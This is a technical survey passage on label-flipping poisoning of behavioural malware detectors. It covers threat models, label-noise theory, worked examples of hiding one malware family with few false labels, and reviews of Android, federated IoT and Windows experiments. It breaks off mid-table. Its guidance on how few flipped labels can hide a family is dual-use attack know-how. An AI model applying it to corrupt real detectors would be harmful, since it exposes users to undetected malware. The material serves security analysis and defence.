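# Targeted label flipping against behavioural malware detectors

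## How behavioural malware detectors learn from labels, and what the attacker changes

A behavioural malware detector classifies software by what it does when it runs, such as the files it opens, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts. Developers train it on a large collection of records of this behaviour, each labelled malicious or benign. In a label-flipping attack, someone with access to the labels marks certain malware as benign. The attacker doesn't need to alter the malware, the records or the detector. The developers then train on the corrupted set, and the finished detector classifies similar malware as benign.

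These detectors usually run after other checks. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical product that first checks a new file against blocklists and signatures (byte patterns from known malware), then uses models that examine the file without running it. Only files that these checks leave undecided are allowed to run while the behavioural detector monitors them. If such a file is malware, the infection has already begun, and the product can only try to recognise it fast enough to quarantine it.

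### From a running program to a verdict

A detector's developers can run an Android app in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) or collect a recording from a user's device, called an endpoint. Both methods produce a trace, which is the record of one program's behaviour during one run. Here the trace is a list of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to read a file or wait for an event.

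Most classifiers handle lists of varying length poorly, so developers turn the list of calls into a fixed-length row of numbers, the feature vector. One simple method slides a window three calls wide along the trace and counts each combination. For example, the six calls *read, getuid, epoll_pwait, read, getuid, epoll_pwait* give four windows. The combination *read–getuid–epoll_pwait* occurs twice, and *getuid–epoll_pwait–read* and *epoll_pwait–read–getuid* occur once each. The counts keep the order of calls within a window but lose the order of the windows. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) uses features of this type. One row of its data has 131 occurrences of three consecutive *futex* calls (a call for waiting on locks) and 56 of *epoll_pwait–epoll_pwait–read*, while another row is almost all zeros.

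Behavioural detectors can also use data other than system calls. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) described each network packet by 115 numbers, mostly statistics on the size, count and timing of recent traffic. The detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested use file, registry, process and mutex actions (a mutex is a lock that programs use to coordinate), and treat the trace much like a text document.

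Each sample also has a label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. In a manual labelling pipeline, human analysts decide the label, record it and pass it on to whoever trains the model. It takes less work to derive the label from the verdicts of one or more antivirus engines, often through VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with dozens of engines. Kaya and colleagues labelled their test samples malicious when more than five engines flagged them.

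Each label applies to a sample (a program file), and all traces of that sample share it. Kaya and colleagues used up to four traces per sample when they trained on endpoint recordings, so one false label in such a set can mislabel four training traces.

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make its scores agree with the labels. In the usual form it minimises an average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

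where x_i is the i-th feature vector, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the model's score between 0 and 1, and ℓ a penalty that grows as score and label move apart. A false label enters this sum exactly as a true one does. After training, the detector scores each new trace and calls the program malicious if the score reaches a cut-off τ, the operating threshold.

### Why defenders use behaviour as well as static features

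Static features are properties of the file itself, such as header fields, imported functions, text strings and byte sequences. Extracting them is safe and takes little compute, because the program doesn't have to run. But malware authors can easily change them by packing the program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that its real code appears only at run time. Packing changes the static features and leaves the behaviour the same. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is much harder to change the behaviour while keeping the program harmful.

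Behavioural features have performed less well in measurements than this argument suggests. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, trained models on 67,000 malware samples from 670 families (groups of related malware) together with benign programs. Static features did better than behavioural ones, and combining the two improved results only slightly. They also found no correlation between packing and classification accuracy, which weakens the standard reason for running programs to classify them. Accuracy fell sharply where the recordings lacked behaviour.

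Kaya and colleagues reply that at least 20 antivirus engines had flagged 93% of that malware, and that the benign programs came from a trusted repository, so the comparison leaned towards easy cases. A deployed behavioural detector gets the harder cases that static checks could not settle.

Saul and colleagues trained on one month of Windows samples and tested on the following twelve months. For malware from families it had trained on, a static model missed under 5% for the first nine months, but about 15% by the end. Detection rules based on behaviour missed between 3% and 7% throughout. However, a large language model wrote those rules and decided the unclear cases. Conventional classifiers trained on the same behaviour reports did get worse over the year, so behavioural data alone can't explain the stability.

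What does hold up is that the two kinds of feature fail on different samples. The behavioural rules missed mainly malware that had crashed or had detected the sandbox and stayed quiet, leaving a nearly empty report, and neither problem affects static analysis. A majority vote between the static model, the rules and the language model caught 96.4% of malware with 0.03% false alarms, against 93.6% and 0.10% for the static model alone. (All of this concerns sandbox recordings; detectors do considerably worse on users' machines.)

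### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

A confusion matrix counts verdicts against true labels. Saul and colleagues gave 1,000 behaviour reports to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and asked for a verdict on each. Converted from percentages to counts, the result was:

| | Called malicious | Called benign | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 malicious samples | 481 | 16 | 3 |
| 500 benign samples | 44 | 456 | 0 |

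Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malware that the detector catches, here 481 of 500, or 96.2%. The false positive rate is the share of benign programs that it wrongly flags, here 44 of 500, or 8.8%. This false positive rate makes the detector useless on its own, because in a stream of a million files, a thousand of them malicious, it would catch 962 malicious files and raise about 88,000 false alarms.

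When defenders raise the operating threshold, they get fewer false alarms but miss more malware. The static model in the same study had a threshold of 0.983. It gave a score of 0.36 to a sample from fynloski, a malware family absent from its training data, so the file passed as benign. A threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged every benign program scoring above 0.36.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random malicious sample scores higher than a random benign one, so random guessing gives 50%. A detector can have a high AUC but poor recall at the low false positive rates defenders need. One of Kaya and colleagues' models had an AUC of 87.5% on endpoint traces but caught only 49.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

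None of these measures is designed to detect an attack on one family. Suppose a trained detector had produced the table above, and ten of the 481 detected samples belonged to one family. If an attacker then caused the detector to classify that family as benign, recall would fall from 96.2% to 94.2%, and the false positive rate would not change. The attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen samples that the trained model misclassifies as intended, would be 100%.

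### What the label-only attacker can and cannot do

A label-only attacker can change training labels but cannot directly alter the traces recorded by the sandbox or endpoint, the feature extraction, the training code, the model's parameters or the deployed detector. The attacker might be a dishonest analyst, or an intruder with write access to the database where analysts store their decisions.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the field's reference vocabulary. Its glossary defines label flipping as data poisoning in which "an adversary is restricted to changing the training labels". The main text has a looser definition, in which an adversary generates training examples with incorrect or altered labels. That would also allow new samples. The glossary definition fits here, and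 it agrees with the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), in which the attacker changes the labels but not the data. None of the six attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy covers control of labels alone. The closest, "label limit", describes an attacker who lacks control of the labels.

Three percentages describe how much the attacker changes. Suppose a training set has 10,000 traces, 4,000 of them malicious, and 200 of those come from one family. If the attacker relabels 100 of the 200 as benign, the flip rate (the share of malicious labels changed to benign) is 50% within the family and 2.5% across all malware. The poisoning budget (the corrupted share of the whole training set) is 1%. Reports of "1% poisoning" and "50% flipped" could therefore describe the same attack.

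Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system. Gray-box attackers fall in between. To flip one family's labels, an attacker needs to know only enough to recognise that family's samples in the labelling queue, though an attacker who also knows the model can choose more damaging labels. Ramirez and colleagues assumed, for one of their attacks, that the attacker had access to the dataset and its list of features.

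The attacker wants the deployed detector to score new, unmodified samples of the chosen malware below the threshold. The attacker also wants performance on everything else to stay close to normal, because developers would notice a large drop in the standard metrics during testing and would not ship the model.

In this threat model, the attacker flips labels before or during training. Once the developers deploy the detector, it is a frozen model, meaning its parameters no longer change. Any labels flipped or corrected after that change the dataset but not the detector. Freezing is a simplification, since vendors keep updating their models on new data, and each retraining is another chance for the attacker to corrupt the detector or for the defender to repair it.

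Threat models can also easily leave unstated whether the attacker can alter the validation labels. Developers use labelled data to set the detector's operating threshold as well as to train it. If malware in the validation set is labelled benign, each correct detection of it counts as a false alarm, and the developers may raise the threshold as a result.

### Neighbouring attacks, and honest mistakes

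In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies a malicious program until the trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. Label flipping instead changes the model by corrupting its training labels, so the malware can stay the same.

Attackers can also obtain false labels indirectly, by putting altered files where developers collect training data. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a few bytes in malware so that antivirus engines classified it as benign, expecting developers to collect the file along with its false label. This attacker, like one who only changes labels, aims to get the original, unmodified malware past the trained detector, but must supply new files and doesn't need access to the label store. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) made benign apps look malicious to antivirus engines. They distinguish their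 method from label flipping because the attacker never assigns a label directly.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the training data but cannot change the labels, which is the reverse of label flipping. Lan and colleagues use "dirty-label" for attacks that change both.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model err when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker plants the rule during training and later adds the trigger to any input they want misclassified, so NIST's taxonomy lists backdoors as requiring control of both training and test data. Changing labels alone can plant a backdoor, at least in image models. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced FLIP, an attack in which the attacker supplies only the labels during training. Changing 3% of the labels on 50,000 small photographs made the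 model misclassify 99.7% of test images from the chosen class when they carried the trigger. Unlike someone who only flips a family's labels, a backdoor attacker must also add the trigger to each program at deployment.

Honest mistakes are harder to separate from attacks, because the training data doesn't record anyone's intentions. Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental flaws out of their taxonomy, but such flaws are common. When Dambra and colleagues rechecked 239,417 malware samples after 54 days, antivirus engines had changed their verdicts enough to move 9.7% of the samples to a different family. These errors concern which family a sample belongs to, not whether it is malware. Accidental errors can also be systematic. A team that mislabels every sample of a new family produces the same training set as an attacker who flips that family's labels, and only evidence from outside the data,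 such as access logs or a second analyst's opinion, could distinguish the two.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

Papers on label flipping use "targeted" in two ways. Ramirez and colleagues call an attack targeted when it flips labels of one class only, from malicious to benign, instead of flipping both classes at random. Such an attack is aimed at malware in general. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for an attack that changes the model's behaviour on particular inputs or individuals, and NIST's glossary similarly refers to a small number of targeted samples. NIST also describes subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker attacks a whole group of samples with shared features, and a malware family is such a group.

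The difference affects how to interpret a result, because an attack that is targeted in Ramirez and colleagues' sense may have to corrupt a large part of the malware labels and may noticeably lower overall recall, while an attack on one family may do neither. The first kind can be called *class-wide flipping*, which changes malicious labels to benign at random across all malware. The second can be called *family-targeted flipping*, which does so only for one malware family or one kind of behaviour. The word "targeted" is best kept for attacks on chosen families or samples.

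## What theory predicts when malicious labels become benign

Label noise theory predicts the effects of both kinds of flipping from one short equation. Under ideal conditions, class-wide flipping lowers the detector's scores but keeps them in the same order, so developers can repair the damage by moving a threshold. Family-targeted flipping changes the order, and a small number of false labels can hide a whole family.

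### The probability behind the corrupted labels

Let η(x) be the probability that a program with trace x is malicious. It can lie between 0 and 1, because a harmful and a harmless program sometimes leave the same trace, for instance when both crash at start-up. Let ρ(x) be the chance that the attacker flips the label if the program is malicious. The attacker leaves benign labels alone. A trace then has a malicious label only if the program is malicious and the attacker did not flip it, which has probability

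η̃(x) = (1 − ρ(x)) η(x).

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) give a general form in which benign labels can flip too. If a benign label at x flips with probability ρ₀(x), the right-hand side gains the term ρ₀(x)(1 − η(x)), which is zero here.

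Now take an ideal learner, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. Training brings its score for each trace to η̃(x), because the labels contain no other information. With a threshold of 1/2, it calls a trace malicious only where (1 − ρ(x))η(x) exceeds 1/2, or equivalently where

η(x) > 1 / (2(1 − ρ(x))).

This is the one-sided case of a lemma that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* for flip rates that depend only on the true class.

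| Flip rate ρ | η must exceed | Threshold on the learned score that restores the original rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

Even a trace that is certainly malicious scores only 1/2 at a flip rate of 0.5, and less at higher rates. Benign verdicts never change, because these flips can only lower a score.

Solving the same inequality for ρ gives 1 − 1/(2η), the flip rate below which the ideal detector still flags a trace as malware. This limit is 50% for a trace that is certain to be malware, 37.5% for one with η = 0.8, and only 17% for one with η = 0.6. Moderate class-wide flipping should therefore make a detector miss doubtful cases first, such as malware that did little in the sandbox and left a nearly empty trace. If behaviour separated the two classes perfectly, the ideal detector would catch all malware until the flip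 rate reached 50%, and then miss all of it.

Real detectors rarely use a threshold of 1/2. For a general threshold τ, the cut-off becomes τ/(1 − ρ), so even samples that are certain to be malware fall below it once ρ exceeds 1 − τ. A detector with a high threshold, chosen to keep false alarms rare, therefore tolerates far fewer false labels.

### Why the ranking survives class-wide flipping

In class-wide flipping, ρ is the same for every malicious trace. This is called class-conditional noise, because the chance of a false label depends only on the true class. The flipping multiplies every η(x) by the same positive number, 1 − ρ, so it cannot change which of two traces scores higher. If η is 0.9 for one trace and 0.6 for another, a flip rate of 0.3 turns the scores into 0.63 and 0.42. The order stays the same, although the second score drops below 1/2.

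Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) proved in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that, when labels are flipped in both directions, every cut-off on the clean data corresponds to some cut-off on the corrupted data, provided that the total noise stays below a limit. The ideal detectors for the two sets therefore have the same curve of recall against false positive rate, and the same AUC. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same noise model to particle data, concludes that "the only difficulty lies in finding the decision threshold".

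Natarajan and colleagues derived the right threshold, which for one-sided flips is (1 − ρ)/2, as shown in the last column of the table. They also showed that developers can get the same effect during training by penalising errors on the two labels differently. On synthetic data with overlapping classes, their corrected methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

Developers don't usually know ρ, but they can sometimes estimate it. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) uses the range of the learned scores. If some traces are certainly malicious, their score after training is 1 − ρ, so a highest score of 0.7 suggests that 30% of malicious labels have flipped. Developers can also set the threshold without estimating ρ. Placing it at the share of training samples labelled malicious minimises the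 average of the two classes' error rates on clean data.

The repair needs more data as the flip rate rises. At ρ = 0.9 all the scores lie between 0 and 0.1, so a small estimation error can put two traces in the wrong order. The AUC bound from that 2015 paper allows a given estimation error to lower AUC by up to 1/(1 − ρ) times as much as it would with clean labels, which is ten times as much at this flip rate.

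It also needs a threshold set on clean data. If the attacker also flips 30% of the malicious labels in a validation set of 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign traces, 13,000 traces will be labelled benign, 3,000 of them malware. Developers who allow a measured false positive rate of 1% will accept 130 alarms on those traces. Even a detector that never flags a benign program could catch at most 130 of the 3,000 mislabelled malware traces, and since the attacker picked them at random, its recall on all malware would be at most about 4%. Flipping only 5% would still cap recall at about 21%. In both cases the detector's ranking of traces is intact, and a few thousand traces known to be benign would be enough to find a sensible threshold.

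Corrupted test labels also distort AUC, though less severely. Under a formula in Menon and colleagues' 2015 paper, a detector with a true AUC of 99% would have a measured AUC of 87.7% on the set with 30% flipped. The same formula applies to every detector, so the one with the highest measured AUC also has the highest true AUC.

An uneven flip rate can still preserve the ranking. Suppose the flip rate ρ depends only on η, and falls or stays level as η rises. Then 1 − ρ never falls as η rises, so the product (1 − ρ)η rises too. Menon and colleagues (2016) prove a broader version and consider such noise a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. An attack on a well-known family reverses this pattern, because the flip rate is highest on traces whose true label is obvious.

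### A family of 200 traces

Suppose a training set has 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign traces. 200 of the malicious traces come from one family and are nearly identical, and no other traces resemble them. An attacker relabels 120 of the 200 as benign.

The poisoning budget is 120 out of 20,000, or 0.6%. The flip rate is 1.2% across all malware but 60% within the family. Every trace in the family has η = 1, so the ideal score falls to 0.4 and the detector classifies the whole family as benign, including the 80 traces with correct labels and any future samples that behave the same way. If the detector previously caught all malware, and new malware has the same mix of families, recall falls from 100% to 98%.

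If the attacker had spread the same 120 flips at random over all malware, only two or three would have affected samples in the family. The cut-off on η would have moved from 0.5 to 0.506, which would have changed almost no verdicts.

After targeted label flipping, developers would have to lower the detection threshold to 0.4 to catch the family again, and the detector would then also flag every benign program that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The attack has given the family a lower score than programs that are much less likely to be malicious.

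With a threshold of 1/2, the attacker must flip 101 of the family's 200 labels. A higher threshold can require far fewer flips. If a behavioural detector used the 0.983 threshold of Saul and colleagues' static model, and its scores were accurate probabilities, four flips would be enough, because the family's score would fall to 196/200, or 0.98. This is a limiting case, since trained models seldom fit a small group so exactly, but it shows that defenders can't safely assume an attacker must flip more than half the family.

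Programs that behave like the family also change the number of flips the attacker needs. If 100 correctly labelled traces from a related family were indistinguishable from these 200, only 120 of the 300 labels would be false, and the attack would fail at a threshold of 1/2. The attacker would need 151 flips. If instead 50 benign programs behaved the same way, 76 flips would be enough.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, prove a general form of the majority argument. They treat the data as a mixture of separate groups and study a learner that gives every member of a group the same verdict. Such a learner minimises its errors by choosing each group's most common label, so an attacker who flips more than half of a group's labels controls the group's verdict. Their formal theorem allows the attacker a budget of twice the group's expected size, and the chance that the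 attack fails then shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already tested attacks on groups in other kinds of data. In one experiment on small photographs, 126 poisoned images caused a 74% error rate on the chosen group while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to normal. Their attacker added new mislabelled samples instead of changing existing labels, so the counts don't transfer directly to label flipping. The attacker could define a group by annotations or by clustering the model's internal representations, and Gupta and colleagues note that clustered groups are easier to poison. A malware family is closer to an annotated group. Its name may cover several versions that behave differently, and the attacker then has to make wrong labels outnumber correct ones in each version.

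A better training method can't recover the family from these labels alone. The same training data could arise without an attack, if the 200 traces shared some piece of behaviour and 120 of the programs really were benign. "Benign" would then be the best verdict, so any method that correctly flags the family when the labels are flipped would give the wrong verdict when they are genuine.

Im and Grigas (2023) showed in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when flip rates can vary with the features, the worst-case error of any method is at least proportional to the average noise rate, unless developers have some clean samples or can make strong assumptions about the data. Similarly, *Label Noise* (2024) shows that training that ignores the noise comes close to the best worst-case guarantee available. Both results consider only the labels and features, so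 an analyst who re-examines a few of the 200 programs adds information that the theorems exclude.

### Why real learners depart from the ideal

Real training sets are finite, and each type of model combines the labels of similar traces in its own way. A nearest-neighbour detector does so most openly. It finds the k training traces most similar to a new one and takes the majority label. With k = 5, three false labels produce a wrong verdict. If the attacker has flipped 30% of the labels in that neighbourhood at random, the probability of three or more is

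10(0.3³)(0.7²) + 5(0.3⁴)(0.7) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

The ideal rule would lose none of this malware, but the five-neighbour detector misses about 16% of it. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

| Neighbours k | Malware missed at a 30% local flip rate | Malware missed at a 60% local flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

Using more neighbours brings the detector closer to the ideal, which helps the defender below a 50% flip rate and the attacker above it. Cannings and colleagues proved that, if both classes have the same error rate and the number of neighbours (k) grows with the training set but more slowly, the detector still converges to the best possible accuracy with nearly half the labels wrong. They attribute earlier pessimism about nearest-neighbour methods to experiments with small datasets and small k.

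The table assumes that labels flip independently, but in malware data several traces of one program share a label. If four of the five nearest traces come from the same sample, one false label determines the classification, and averaging gives almost no protection. A large neighbourhood can also extend beyond a small family. With k = 501, at least 301 of the neighbours of a trace from the 200-trace family would come from outside that family, and their labels would determine the result.

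Decision trees split the traces into groups, called leaves, by testing their features, and usually give each leaf its majority label. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) shows that, in a leaf with enough samples, label flipping doesn't change the majority if the flip rate is below 50% and the same for both classes. If the leaf contains only one true class, the rates can differ between classes as long as they stay below 50%. A leaf that holds only our 200-trace family therefore behaves like the ideal learner. But a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf has a single label can put a falsely labelled trace in a leaf of its own. It then behaves more like a detector with k = 1, and misses new malware that lands in that leaf.

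Boosting adds simple models, often small trees, one after another. AdaBoost, its best-known form, gives extra weight to samples that the earlier models got wrong. A sample with a flipped label keeps being counted as an error, so its weight keeps growing. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof that a broad class of boosting methods is inherently ill-suited to random label noise, even when the noise would not affect the ideal classifier.

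Large neural networks have enough parameters to fit unusual samples individually, which is often called memorisation. This can help a detector learn a rare malware family from only a handful of training traces. It also lets the network learn a false label for a small group without changing how it classifies anything else. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text data and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable to attacks on groups. They didn't test malware detectors, so for behavioural traces this remains a prediction.

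Linear models give each feature one weight and add up the results, so they have much less freedom to treat a small group separately. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, show how labels affect such a model. For most common losses, the average loss splits into a part that doesn't depend on the labels and a part that depends on them only through one average,

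μ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is a feature vector and yᵢ is now +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. Each flip changes μ by −2xᵢ/n. In the example, the 120 flips together subtract only 1.2% of the family's feature vector from μ.

Whether that small change hides the family depends on the family's features. If the family makes a sequence of system calls that appears in no other program, the weight for that sequence affects only this family's scores. Training can then fit the family's mostly benign labels without increasing errors on other programs, and if there is no penalty on large weights, the family's average score falls to 0.4, as in the ideal case. If the family shares all its features with other malware, the correct labels on that malware keep the weights from changing much, and the detector may still detect the family. The family's size alone is a poor predictor of the outcome. Earlier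 work on linear models, reviewed by Gupta and colleagues, found no correlation between a group's size and how easily an attacker could poison it.

Flipping labels can damage a linear model even when the flips are spread evenly. Cannings and colleagues analysed linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and draws a straight boundary between them. Flipping both classes' labels at the same rate left the boundary's direction correct but usually put it in the wrong place, unless the classes were equally common. Manwani and Sastry's *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (2011) compared training losses and found that minimising the number of errors tolerates noise well, squared error tolerates only uniform noise, and the other losses they studied do not tolerate noise.

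Cannings and colleagues reach a more favourable result for support vector machines, which separate classes with a wide-margin boundary. Their version allows a boundary of any shape, and under their conditions it learns at the same rate as with clean labels. This flexibility explains much of the disagreement between the results, since guarantees that hold when a model can represent any scoring function may fail when its boundary must be straight. Their conditions also require that the noise leave the ideal verdicts unchanged, which rules out a malware family with 60% of its labels flipped.

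## Experiments that flipped labels in malware training data

Most experiments on malware data flip labels at random, often in both classes, and report a single accuracy for all samples. They can show how much mislabelling across a whole class a detector tolerates, but not whether it has stopped detecting a particular family. Of the experiments described here, only one relabelled records of running malware as benign, and it did not measure detection of any family separately.

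### Android system calls

Ramirez and colleagues ran that experiment on their dataset of system calls made by Android apps, including apps that secretly send data off the phone. The features are the three-call counts described earlier. They trained five kinds of classifier on 60% of the data and tested them on 20%. With correct labels, all five were more than 97% accurate.

Their first attack flipped labels at random in both classes, at levels they call 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They report results for four classifiers: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a single decision tree, logistic regression (a linear model) and nearest neighbours. The table shows accuracy, with malware recall in brackets.

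| Level | Random forest | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% (99.7%) | 98.8% (98.9%) | 97.4% (98.5%) | 98.6% (99.3%) |
| 25% | 82.5% (83.4%) | 82.0% (84.3%) | 93.0% (96.5%) | 92.0% (92.9%) |
| 50% | 82.0% (84.3%) | 78.0% (77.8%) | 92.0% (96.0%) | 80.5% (81.1%) |
| 75% | 71.3% (72.4%) | 66.3% (66.6%) | 89.7% (93.5%) | 70.2% (70.1%) |
| 100% | 64.6% (66.4%) | 56.7% (56.7%) | 86.7% (93.1%) | 61.3% (61.2%) |

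Logistic regression lost the least, probably because it has too few parameters to fit individual false labels, whereas a tree can keep splitting until it has fitted them all. The random forest's row at 50% matches the single tree's row at 25% to two decimal places in all five published measures, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

The second attack flipped labels in one direction only. Ramirez and colleagues first built a decision tree to find the call sequences that contribute most to the classification. They then relabelled malicious samples as benign, but only samples in which the chosen sequences occurred at least once. This rule selects malware by what it does, which brings the experiment close to family-targeted flipping. They report the outcome for the decision tree alone:

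| Level | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, malicious to benign | Malware missed, random flips | Malware missed, malicious to benign | False alarms, random flips | False alarms, malicious to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.0% | 87.7% | 16% | 20% | 21% | 1% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 78.2% | 22% | 36% | 22% | 1% |
| 75% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 33% | 52% | 34% | 1% |
| 100% | 56.7% | 58.0% | 43% | 70% | 43% | 1% |

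At the 50% level, the two attacks produce almost the same accuracy, but one-sided flipping hides far more malware (36% against 22%) and causes almost no extra false alarms.

The shares of missed malware (false negatives) and false alarms in this table aren't listed in the paper and depend on an interpretation of its figures. Ramirez and colleagues write that the one-sided attack sharply increases false negatives and so damages recall. But their listed recall barely changes, from 98.54% to 98.91%, while precision, the share of "positive" verdicts that are correct, falls from 98.48% to 49.45%. These figures fit their description only if "positive" means benign. The detector then still recognises nearly all benign apps, but about half of the apps it calls benign are malware. Their AUC values equal the average of the two classes' recall, as happens when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts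 instead of scores, so malware recall is twice the AUC minus the listed recall. At the highest level that gives 2 × 64.21 − 98.91, or 29.5%. Code that mistakenly flipped benign labels to malicious could have produced the same table, so this reading depends on the authors' account of what they did.

### What a "poison rate" of 100% can mean

The "poison rate" in Ramirez and colleagues' experiments is not the share of training labels that were false. If they had inverted every label, a good learner would have learned the opposite of the truth, and the decision tree's accuracy would have dropped to about 1%. Instead, accuracy was 56.65% for the decision tree, 64.59% for the random forest and 86.66% for logistic regression, so more than half of the labels must have stayed correct.

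A decision tree that fits every training label makes errors on new data about as often as those labels are false. The tree's 43% error at the "100%" level therefore suggests that only roughly 43% of the labels were false.

The procedure in the paper's flow chart could produce this number. The attacker picks a sample at random, flips its label, and repeats until the desired percentage is reached. If the program can pick the same sample twice, the second flip restores the correct label, and about 43% of the labels are false after as many picks as there are samples. But this would make 32% of labels false at the "50%" level, where the tree's error was only 22%. At the top level, 50% of labels would be false if the attacker instead gave each picked sample a random label or added a flipped copy of every sample to the original data. None of these three readings matches the results at all four levels,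 so the results can't be placed on a scale of true flip rates.

The one-sided results follow a simpler pattern, with the tree missing 20%, 36%, 52% and 70% of malware, close to a straight line. A tree that fits every label would produce these results if about 70% of the malware contained the chosen call sequences and the attacker relabelled a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of that 70%. It would then miss new malware at about the rate at which the attacker had mislabelled the training malware, like the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

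On that reading, the attack hid all the malware that has the chosen sequences, and the 30% still detected at the highest level is the malware that lacks them. Ramirez and colleagues did not report recall separately for malware with and without the sequences. Doing so would have settled the question and provided the first direct measurement of an attack on one kind of behaviour.

### Network traffic and device activity

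In federated learning, participants called clients each train a model on their own data and send only the updated parameters to a server, which combines them. A dishonest client can flip any of its own labels without anyone else seeing them, but it can't change other clients' labels.

Rey and colleagues tested label flipping on network traffic from nine household devices, such as doorbells, thermostats and security cameras, recorded both in normal use and while infected with the Mirai or BASHLITE botnet malware. In each run, eight clients jointly trained a small neural network, each using traffic from a different device, with the ninth device's traffic excluded from training. With no labels flipped, the network caught 99.98% of attack traffic on the eight known devices.

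The paper describes three label-flipping attacks. The first changes attack labels to benign to try to reduce recall to zero, the second changes benign labels to attack to try to cause constant false alarms, and the third flips all labels. The experiments tested only the third, because it combines the other two, with malicious clients flipping all of their labels. Results are F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged over 45 runs.

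When the server combined the clients' models by taking the median of each parameter, one malicious client out of eight reduced F1 to 90% on average, and to 0% in at least one run. Three malicious clients reduced the average to about 14%. The median was meant as a defence and did protect the model against clients that sent extreme parameters, but plain averaging worked better against flipped labels.

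These numbers are weak evidence about hiding malware, because 95% of each client's traffic in this experiment was benign. A malicious client with 79,000 training samples therefore relabelled about 75,000 benign samples as attacks and only about 4,000 attack samples as benign, so most of its flips pushed the model towards false alarms. A model that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 10% on this data, so an average of 14% may mostly reflect false alarms. The average also includes runs with the opposite failure, where F1 was 0% because the model caught no attack traffic at all.

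A later experiment is closer to one-sided flipping. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) recorded 75 kinds of internal event, such as processor, memory, file and network activity, on four Raspberry Pi computers used as radio sensors. The malicious programs were eight altered versions of the sensor software that falsify the sensor's measurements. One of the detectors was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and raises an alarm when it reproduces a new recording badly.

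This kind of autoencoder is trained without labels, on data assumed to be normal. The malicious clients broke that assumption by each training on recordings of a different attack, which amounts to labelling malicious traces benign. With plain averaging, one malicious client among twelve pushed F1 below 70%, and four ruined the model. Using the median instead kept F1 above 60% with up to two malicious clients.

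Even without malicious clients, the detector missed almost all recordings of two of the eight attacks, which limits its F1 to about 86% on a test set with equal numbers of each behaviour. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report one F1 per device type for all eight attacks combined. A client that trained on one attack as if it were normal behaviour may have hidden only that attack or several others as well, and these cases can't be distinguished from the combined score. They also flipped labels for a conventional two-class detector, but in both classes.

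No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to test label flipping on API calls, system calls or hardware counters (which count low-level processor events). The recent work uses static features.

### Static features of Windows programs

The largest of the static experiments, reported in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (2023), has serious faults. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam used 216,352 Windows files, 140,849 of them malware, each described by 54 features. They trained eight kinds of model on 85% of the files, first with the original labels and then with 10% and 20% of the labels flipped in both classes.

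| Model | Test accuracy, original labels | Test accuracy, 10% flipped | Test accuracy, 20% flipped | Training accuracy, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.42% | 86.59% | 82.15% | 87.41% |
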